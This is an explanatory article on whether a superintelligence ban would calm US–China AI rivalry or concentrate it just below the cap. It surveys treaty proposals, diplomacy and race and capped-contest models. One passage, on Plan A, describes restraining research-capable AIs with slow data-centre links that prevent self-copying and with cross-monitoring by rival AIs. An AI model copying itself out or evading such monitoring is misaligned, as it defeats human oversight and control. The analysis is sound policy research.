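# US–China competition under a ban on superintelligence: does the race end, or move to just below the line?

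## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid, and what would it leave free?

A ban on superintelligence is a proposed rule, usually an agreement between governments, that would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people while leaving weaker AI legal. Researchers, campaigners and forecasters have published several versions since October 2025. The detailed ones start with the United States and China, because companies in those two countries do most of the work on frontier AI. Both governments also see AI as a source of economic and military strength. A ban would limit how capable their AI could become without ending their competition over it, and people disagree about what would happen below that limit.

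### The terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary a little between proposals, and the differences would matter in a treaty. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, counts any AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition under which an AI is superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training whether a new AI would meet that test, so the paper's draft treaty relies on a measurable proxy.

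Automated AI research means AI systems improving AI with little or no human labour. It worries people because each improved AI could do the next round of research faster, leading to very rapid progress known as an intelligence explosion. Scher and colleagues think that substantially superhuman AI might follow within months or a few years of AI becoming able to run its own research. Some proposals therefore try to stop the research as well as the superhuman AI it would produce.

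A ceiling, or "the line", is an agreed limit on AI capability or on an input that stands in for it. The usual input is training compute, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

### Three places to draw the line

The simplest proposal is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. The first signers included AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, and right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

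The Statement would forbid only the development of superintelligence. It contains no measure of capability or compute, no inspectors and no penalties. It also doesn't mention automated AI research, so a government could endorse it in full and still let its companies automate their laboratories up to the last stage before superintelligence. The signers want to keep a broad range of AI. The release that Hardin wrote mentions controllable tools for health, energy and education, and quotes the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asking for AI that can "strengthen national security", so at least some supporters expect military AI to continue. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, says it is not a ban "in the usual sense". He reads it as a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading, the prohibition would be something like a licensing condition.

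A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which is far more detailed and sets a far lower limit. The draft bans every new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before starting them, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve. Smaller runs would need neither a report nor approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a model after its first large run. The draft counts any new training of a model older than the treaty as post-training, so nobody could build a much stronger model on top of a powerful existing one.

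The draft would let anyone keep computing power equal to sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips in one place without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running in a low-precision number format at half their peak speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second in total. A cheat with one undeclared cluster of this size could reach the monitored band, at 10^22 FLOP, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the banned zone, at 10^24.

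When Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it was slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Between 50 and 100 models were already over the limit in mid-2025. Developers have kept building since, so the limit would now be far below the frontier. The draft allows a technical body to change the limit, subject to American and Chinese veto.

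Despite the low training limit, owners could keep running the models they already had, in monitored data centres. The AI in daily use would stay about as capable as it was on the day the treaty took effect, even if nobody could legally train a comparable model again. This allowance was reasonable in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that existing systems did not obviously seem able to advance work on superintelligence much just by running. They add that if somebody trains an AI that can substantially automate AI development, governments would need to control its use too, which takes more invasive inspection. If diplomats took up the draft now, the terms it needed would depend a good deal on how close current models are to that point.

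A limit on compute also weakens over time unless research slows. Better methods have historically cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, since 3^4 is 81. A single invention can bring a larger saving. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold. So the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways of spreading a training run over scattered sites where inspectors would miss it. A research division would sort all such work into a controlled class, which scientists could pursue under monitoring, and a banned class.

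Outside those areas, the draft encourages AI for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots with specific jobs. Systems for self-driving cars and medical technology could get exemptions to train above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The draft restricts research that advances general cognitive ability or undermines verification, and by that test a narrow system for guiding missiles looks as acceptable as one for finding drugs. Factories could keep making AI chips, with inspectors tracking each one, although the United States and China could jointly cap yearly output so that neither stockpiled chips for a quick exit. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last, potentially for decades, until researchers have a years-long record of success in making AI safe.

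"AI 2040: Plan A", published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, puts its line much higher. The project is a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, known for an earlier scenario called AI 2027. The plan is a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments should do, and the group stresses that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, action by Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, describe the bargain as a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions.

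The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the old ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models there under a ceiling that both countries raise together at the same rate. Everyone in the world can use the results. In the mid-2030s the two governments pause the ceiling at AIs roughly as good as the top human geniuses, while those AIs work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. In the story the pause ends around 2040, but according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A lets it continue indefinitely if alignment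 stays unsolved.

Plan A would stop just short of superintelligence. MIRI's draft aims to halt progress before anyone has an AI that can automate AI research, whereas Plan A would let both countries run millions or even billions of AIs that could probably do it. To restrain these AIs, Plan A would keep data centre connections too slow for an AI to copy itself out in any reasonable time, and would have AIs from other companies and countries watch everything it does. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, the plan's defenders pointed out that it also includes significant attempts to slow the discovery of better algorithms. Alexander acknowledges that none of the methods for controlling these AIs would work on a true superintelligence.

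Plan A would still allow enormous economic growth below that ceiling. Astral Codex Ten describes AIs that can take over most white-collar jobs, annual growth in double and then triple digits, and a payment to every citizen that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. These figures come from a scenario, so they illustrate how much the plan would permit but aren't reliable forecasts. Plan A's designers worry that a country that grew much faster than its rival could become strong enough to crush it without building superintelligence, so the plan confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. The same publication also includes a stricter option, Plan S, which readers in the discussion took to mean a delay of more than 25 years. One of the scenario's writers replied that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

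### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not agreed on any limit on AI capability or training compute, and neither government has adopted any of the three proposals.

The United States and China have agreed only to talk. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. According to the White House, the two sides agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred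 term. The dialogue is therefore about AI in general, and its name implies no intention to forbid anything.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating the incident channel when he met Chinese officials before the summit. Berkowitz reports that some people have likened it to a Cold War "red telephone". Such a channel could help the two governments defuse a serious incident, but it would not limit how capable AI may become.

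The heads of the leading American AI companies have asked for something milder than a ceiling. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Within hours Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly backed him (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Pacing means holding AI progress to the speed at which safety work advances. It limits how fast capabilities may improve but sets no maximum, and the four men have not yet agreed on what "slow" would mean in practice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken on its own.

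Amodei argued in a September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because projects under the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it might have only around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Anthropic wants to protect the lead while it slows down, and its policy chief, Sarah Heck, has urged the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Amodei also called for trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. On the day the essay came out, David Sacks, a former Trump official, promoted the opposite view, that slowing down simply lets adversaries catch up.

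### Two claims about what a ceiling would do

Two opposed accounts describe what the rivalry would look like if the two governments agreed on a line and both stayed below it.

One argument is that a ban would ease the rivalry between the US and China. If neither country can get the technology that would let it dominate the other, each has less reason to rush or to fear that the other will get it first.

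According to the concentration claim, a ban would concentrate US–China competition just below the limit it sets. Companies and armed forces would keep competing with the systems the agreement permits, and would push those systems as close to the limit as they could. Both countries would then be close to superintelligence and ready to build it if the agreement failed or if either suspected that the other was about to build it.

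## Why might taking away the winning prize calm the race?

States have two reasons to race for superintelligence. One is that the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states, including nuclear powers. The other is that even a state with no wish to dominate anyone may fear subordination to a rival that gets there first. A ban on superintelligence might ease the rivalry by weakening both motives.

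Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that advocates of an American race mostly appeal to fear. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America holds back, and it considers Chinese supremacy as bad as losing control. It will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. Now suppose a verified ban cuts the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%. Holding back becomes the safer choice, even though the technology is as dangerous as before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that fear of falling behind could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

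### Racing with less to win

The formal version of the argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins.

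When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. Lower enmity therefore means more caution for the same lead. For two teams with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the formula gives an average disaster risk of 67% at enmity 1, 42% at enmity 0.5 and 23% at enmity 0.25.

Sharing the prize works the same way. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the race model with a pledge by competing firms to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If every firm pledges half, and values the donations as much as its own profits, effective enmity halves. In the two-team case above, that would cut the risk from 67% to 42%.

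### When a pause suits both sides

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pausing state that wins has none. The 15% is an assumption based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

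Four other quantities decide what the states do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead. At 0 the two states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, uses the same scale. At C = 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
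- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can outweigh a lead in capability.

A state that races while its rival pauses improves its odds of winning, and the gain is larger when σ is low. If the two states are equal and σ is 0.1, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Each state has to weigh that gain against the 15% chance that its victory turns into a catastrophe.

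Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each will pause if the other does, but will race if the other races. In Safe Harmony, both pause regardless of what the other does. Subversion occurs only when one state is far ahead. The frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

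Their formulas give these thresholds for two equal states:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause is stable if C is at least | A state pauses even against a racing rival if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves how bad leaders must think losing control would be for a mutual pause to be stable. At 1, they would have to think it more than one and a half times as bad as victory is good, while at 0.7 they could accept a pause even if they thought losing control somewhat less bad than victory is good. Greater uncertainty about who would win helps about as much. A gap in capability makes agreement harder, because the laggard needs a stronger reason to stop. When the winner's advantage is 1, a frontrunner's lead of 0.1 raises the laggard's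 threshold from 1.59 to 2.79.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because concern about AI has been rising since 2023. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This is evidence that more people worry about AI, but it doesn't show whether officials in Washington or Beijing think losing control of AI would be worse than losing the race.

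The model also differs from a ban because one state still wins when both pause. It wins safely, with odds that depend on the capability gap, so the pause is a slower and safer race. Roussel and colleagues have shown that a smaller prize makes a pause easier to keep. The calming claim also requires a ban to make the prize smaller, but their model takes the size of the prize, W, as given, whether or not the states pause.

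### Whether danger alone deters

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees about the effect of C. In Tan's model, a state can invest I to deploy an AI worth V. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise both states suffer the same disaster, which therefore cancels out when a state compares leading with following. If the loser's share of the prize is S, a state deploys once V reaches I / ((1 − 2S)π). This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the disaster, so a worse disaster does not delay deployment.

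The two models differ because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses and wins avoids the catastrophe. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy a system just as likely to fail, so a state that waits gains no safety. Which assumption fits better depends partly on timing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the choice before a race begins. According to Tan, they found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

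A smaller prize slows the race in both models. With I at 1 and π at 0.5, Tan's states deploy at a value of 2 if the loser gets nothing, and at 10 if the loser gets 40% of the prize. If they share the prize equally, neither has any reason to rush. Enmity, the winner's advantage and Tan's 1 − 2S, where S is the loser's share, all measure the gap between winning and losing. This agreement is the best theoretical support for the claim that taking away the prize would calm the race, because the prize matters even if leaders never come to fear AI itself.

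An experiment with 341 people also suggests that danger does little to deter people when speed is still rewarded. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even in the version with the highest private risk, and about as often when the maximum risk was 0.9 as when it was 0.6. However, governments have more to lose than volunteers in a game.

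In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three competing companies in a scenario where racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If arriving early no longer improved a company's chance of the commercial prize, the risk would fall to 12%. Making the contest half as sensitive to speed would reduce it only to 49%.

Those numbers come from an illustrative scenario about companies, and how much of the risk is attributed to the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Each company in the model also ignores much of the harm that its research could do to the others. If Gan corrects that first and leaves the contest in place, the risk falls to 33%. Removing the contest then accounts for 39% of the improvement that full coordination would bring, compared with 91% when Gan removes it first.

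### How much trust a ban needs

A state that would rather nobody raced might still race if it didn't trust its rival to hold back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that this would make racing for it extremely dangerous. A rival might attack before the project was finished. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their country's democratic institutions.

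Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, the usual picture of an arms race, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Here racing is better only if the other side is likely to race. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10q for restraint and 2q + (1 − q) for racing, so restraint is better once q exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement.

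The required confidence is low because the payoff for mutual restraint, 10, is much larger than the others. If mutual restraint were worth 3, the required confidence would rise to 50%. If a government believed that it could win alone, keep control and survive, it might value racing alone above mutual restraint, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. A ban could help by making a lone win less likely.

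Even without a ban, one country may struggle to gain a decisive advantage over the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that an AI might need to be far ahead of its rivals to be decisive. For example, an AI at level 30 might overwhelm an opponent at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival that fell behind could steal the leading model, train its own AI on that model's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion might produce a larger lead, but such fast progress would also make the leading state more likely to lose control of its own AI.

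Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these doubts to revise a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is still worth 3 to each state, and a state that holds back alone still gets 0. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and of racing alone from 4 to 3 because victory may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But the revision only makes racing and restraint equal, at 3 each, when the rival holds back. Racing is still better when the rival races, at 1 rather than 0, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, and their argument would be stronger if racing alone were worth less than 3.

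If superintelligence would not bring a decisive win, banning it would do less to calm the race, because the ban would remove less of the reason to compete. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that AI has no finish line and that any lead in software is temporary. He puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months, and expects the advantage to go to whichever country uses AI most effectively across its economy. If he is right, most of what the two countries are competing for would still be available under a ban.

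### How far would spending fall?

A simple model of competitive spending, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, can quantify this. Two rivals spend x and y to win a prize worth V, and the first wins with probability x / (x + y), its share of the total spending. V is the difference in value between winning and losing, so it includes the fear of subordination. If winning is worth 40 and losing is worth −60, V is 100.

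The first rival's expected gain is Vx / (x + y) − x. Spending one more dollar raises its expected winnings by Vy / (x + y)^2, so it keeps spending until that increase falls to one dollar. Equal rivals spend the same amount, so the condition becomes V / 4x = 1, and each spends a quarter of the prize. For a prize of 100, each spends 25 and has an expected gain of 25. If either spent 24 or 26 while the other stayed at 25, its expected gain would fall to 24.98.

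Let L be the value of leading below the line and T the extra value of superintelligence. With no ban, suppose the winner gets both, so the prize is L + T. Under a ban, the prize is L + pT, where p is the chance that the ban fails and the leader gets to superintelligence first. The table shows four cases in which, without a ban, the prize is 100 and each side spends 25.

| L | T | p | Prize under the ban | Spending by each side | Fall in spending |
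|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 5% | 14.5 | 3.6 | 85.5% |
| 10 | 90 | 50% | 55 | 13.8 | 45% |
| 70 | 30 | 5% | 71.5 | 17.9 | 28.5% |
| 70 | 30 | 50% | 85 | 21.3 | 15% |

The ban cuts spending by a fraction (1 − p) × T / (L + T). The cut is large only when the top step makes up most of the prize and the ban is reliable. With L at 70, even a ban that could never fail would cut spending by just 30%.

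Even if a ban cuts spending sharply, the contest can still be mostly about superintelligence. Suppose that leading below the line is worth 10 and superintelligence is worth 1,000. A ban with p at 10% reduces the prize from 1,010 to 110, and spending falls by 89%. But 100 of the remaining 110 comes from the chance of superintelligence, so both states would spend mainly to prepare to reach it if the ban fails.

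### The contest that remains

Most of these race models leave out L. Armstrong and colleagues' model has one AI and one winner. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the only outcomes are a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe, and neither state gains anything from better AI along the way. According to Roussel and colleagues, Abraham and colleagues' model does include returns on investment earned during the race. The models therefore give good reasons to expect less racing towards superintelligence itself, but little basis for predicting whether governments would spend the savings on weaker AI.

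Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from America's broader effort to stay technologically ahead of China, an aim they described in 2024 as dominant in US politics. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because AI's military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. They suggest separate agreements on systems such as autonomous drones and AI for cyberwarfare. Without such agreements, a ban on superintelligence would leave both countries free to compete over those systems.

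*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any gain in capability makes a state more secure relative to its rival, so each has a reason to improve at every level. If a ban capped AI capability at 80, two states at 50 would both still want to reach 80, and each would worry about the other getting there first.

The size of L also depends on where the line is. Plan A sets a high line, so leading below it could be worth a great deal. The limit in MIRI's draft is much lower and leaves less to compete for. If AI below the line could be decisive, the two countries would still fear subordination under the ban, and L would include that fear.

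p also changes over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a mutual pause that benefits both countries, though each is tempted to advance in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up. In Gan's example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. The more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, the less the agreement is worth to either side. Cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, whereas the pause in Plan A would last about five years.

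## What do formal models predict when rivals face a cap?

Most models of an AI race have one prize and no cap, so they can't show how rivals behave when they reach one. The best-known results on capped contests come from economists' work on lobbying, where there is a fixed cap on what each rival may bid. A model published in September 2026 deals with AI directly and has a cap that rises over time. In both cases, rivals often end up exactly at the cap, though for different reasons.

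### When the highest bid wins

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Economists use it to represent contests in which losers can't recover what they spent, such as research races. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) used it to study limits on campaign contributions in the United States, and showed that a cap on each lobbyist's contribution can raise total spending.

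Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger rival and 60 to the weaker one. Without a cap, both vary their bids unpredictably, because each could take advantage of a fixed bid by the other. If the weaker rival always bid 20, the stronger would bid 21, and the weaker would then do better to bid 22 or drop out. In Che and Gale's solution, the stronger rival is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 60, so it spends 30 on average. The weaker rival bids nothing 40% of the time and otherwise bids in the same way, so it spends 18 on average. Together they spend 48, and the stronger rival wins 70% of the time.

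Neither rival can improve on this. If the stronger rival bids b, it wins with probability 0.4 + b/100, so its expected gain is 100 × (0.4 + b/100) − b, which is 40 for any bid up to 60. The weaker rival's expected gain is 60 × b/60 − b, which is always 0.

Now suppose nobody may bid more than 29. If both rivals bid 29, each has an even chance of winning. That chance is worth 30 to the weaker rival, so it expects to gain 30 − 29 = 1, more than the zero it would get by staying out. The chance is worth 50 to the stronger rival, so it expects to gain 50 − 29 = 21. It can't bid more, and it would lose if it bid less. So both bid the cap every time, and total spending rises from 48 to 58. The cap brings the weaker rival back into the contest because the stronger one can no longer outbid it.

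Che and Gale's formulas give these results for other caps:

| Cap | Total spending | Stronger rival's chance of winning | Stronger rival's expected gain | Weaker rival's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 70% | 40 | 0 |
| 45 | 48 | 70% | 40 | 0 |
| 29 | 58 | 50% | 21 | 1 |
| 24 | 48 | 50% | 26 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 40 | 20 |

Only caps between 24 and 30 raise total spending, but rivals cluster at the cap over a much wider range. With a cap of 45, total spending doesn't change, yet the stronger rival bids exactly 45 half the time and the weaker one 30% of the time. Neither ever bids between 30 and 45, because a rival willing to bid that much does better by bidding the full 45. Rivals can therefore gather at the cap, as the concentration claim describes, without spending more in total.

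The two rivals also want different caps. The weaker one gains from any cap below 30, while the stronger one loses from every cap between 10 and 30 because it gives up its advantage without saving enough money to make up for it. By this logic, a leading country has more reason to accept a very low cap than one just low enough to make it and its rival equal.

A cap can raise total spending only if the rivals are unequal. If both value the prize at 100, they spend 100 between them without a cap, and any cap below 50 reduces that to twice the cap. With values of 100 and 90, a cap can raise total spending by at most about 5%, compared with 25% for values of 100 and 60. If the United States and China want the lead about equally and can pursue it at similar cost, a binding cap should therefore leave total spending unchanged or lower it.

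A cap can also attract newcomers. Without one, only the two strongest bidders take part. If a third rival values the prize at 54 and the cap is 17, all three can profitably bid the cap, and together they spend 51, more than the two leaders spent without a cap. Similarly, a ceiling on AI low enough to restrain the leaders might be within reach of other countries.

Che and Gale suggest that their results extend beyond lobbying, and that limiting what each competitor spends on research and development could increase total research spending and bring an innovation sooner. Their real-world evidence is weaker. Spending on congressional races roughly doubled after the United States limited contributions, but they note that other things also changed in those years and that donors had ways around the limits.

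### How far the result extends

In an all-pay auction, bidding one dollar more than a rival guarantees a win. In a Tullock contest, where a larger share of the spending only improves the odds, the same two rivals spend a total of 37.5 without a cap and 34.6 with a cap of 20. Under the cap, the stronger rival spends less, and the weaker one spends slightly more but not enough to make up the difference.

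Later work on lobbying is divided on whether caps reduce total spending. Pastine and Pastine, in *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, assume that the politician awarding the prize already favours one side, and find that tightening a binding cap always reduces expected total contributions. In *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, a lower cap may increase spending in a particular contest but always reduces the total expected beforehand. But Einy, Haimanko and colleagues, in *Common-value All-pay Auctions with Asymmetric Information and Bid Caps*, find that some caps increase total effort when one rival is better informed than the other.

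Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech tested caps in a laboratory experiment (*Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants*, 2016). Weaker contestants tend to give up when they face a much stronger opponent, and caps significantly reduced this discouragement. That supports the first half of Che and Gale's mechanism, in which the cap brings the weaker side back into the contest.

Lobbying also differs from military competition in two ways. A lobbyist who loses gets nothing for the bid, whereas a country that builds the second-best AI can still use it in its factories and defences. Lobbyists who tie have an even chance of the whole prize, but two equally armed states may deter each other. The prospect of a stalemate need not weaken the incentive to arm. If winning is worth 50, a stalemate 0 and losing −50, then a state that matches its rival at the cap instead of losing gains 50, which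 is half the gap between winning and losing, as in lobbying. Both states would therefore still arm up to the limit and end in a stalemate.

The all-pay auction fits best if a slightly better AI would be enough to win a conflict. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. If they are right, the Tullock contest fits better, and a ceiling would be more likely to reduce spending.

### Caps that rivals can exceed at a price

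In Che and Gale's model, no one can exceed the cap. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, point out that people often break real caps or find ways around them. After Ehud Barak won Israel's 1999 election, his party was fined $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance law. American universities must follow strict rules when recruiting student athletes, so the University of Oregon competed for football players by spending $3 million on a locker room.

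In Kaplan and Wettstein's version, a rival can exceed the cap at an extra cost, such as a fine, a risk of punishment or the use of a less efficient substitute. They find that such a cap reduces bids but doesn't change total spending or either side's chance of winning. Each rival still decides how much to spend in all, and whoever spends more still bids more, so the cap only reduces how much bidding that money buys.

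For example, suppose that each unit bid above 20 costs twice as much. With prize values of 100 and 60, the average total bid falls from 48 to about 37. The rivals still spend 48, because about 11 goes on the extra cost of exceeding the cap. An AI ceiling that worked like this would leave both countries with weaker AI, but neither would save any money, because they would spend the difference on concealment or on whatever the agreement left unrestricted, such as running more copies of permitted models.

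In a reply, Che and Gale (2006) accept this result for rivals with equal costs, but show that when costs differ, a cap that rivals can exceed at a penalty can still increase total costs. Suppose both rivals value the prize at 60, but one can produce any bid at half the other's cost. Without a cap, their costs total 30 on average. With a penalty that money can't offset, such as prison, equivalent to a cost of 1 for every unit bid above 20, the average total rises to 40. Because the penalty is the same for both, it reduces the lower-cost rival's relative advantage. That rival's average bid falls from 30 to 23.3, while the other's rises from 15 to 16.7.

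A cap can have the same effect if it covers only one part of a bid. Che and Gale consider lobbyists who combine money with effort, where the stronger one relies more on money. A cap on money can then restrain only the stronger lobbyist, and the closer contest leads the two to put in more overall. A limit on training compute could work this way if one country depended heavily on very large training runs and the other relied more on skilled researchers. The limit would narrow the gap between them and give both a reason to put more into everything else.

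### A limit that rises over time

The lobbying models describe a single round of bidding for a prize that somebody is sure to win. They include neither a shared danger nor time for rivals to react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), includes both. It models two AI companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

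At every moment, each company chooses how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Development has no direct cost. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a steady rate g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. The risk per unit of time, or hazard, never falls as the leader gets further above the threshold, and in most versions it rises. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because AI already above the threshold still exists.

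A company with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profits of exp(αA − βB) per unit of time. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both companies' profits rise when they advance at the same pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2 and β is 1, so one more unit of capability multiplies a company's profits by about 7.4, and a one-unit gain by its rival divides them by about 2.7.

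Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both companies always develop at full speed. The pacing profile depends on where they stand:

- If the companies are level and below the threshold, both race up to it.
- Once they reach it, both slow to speed g and move along it.
- If they are level and slightly above it, both pause until safety research catches up.
- If one is behind, it races to catch up. The leader may race ahead for a while, but then waits for its rival if waiting pays.

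To compare pacing with racing, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, h. This is the constant hazard that would make an endless race, starting from the threshold, exactly as valuable as it is under the actual hazard. Let r be the rate at which companies discount future profits. For each unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), and racing forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + h). Pacing is worth at least as much when

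h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With r at 3 and g at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh choose a risk that rises with distance above the threshold and gives an effective hazard of 0.9. Pacing is then worth 1/2.5 = 0.4 and racing 1/2.9 ≈ 0.345, so both companies would be better off pacing.

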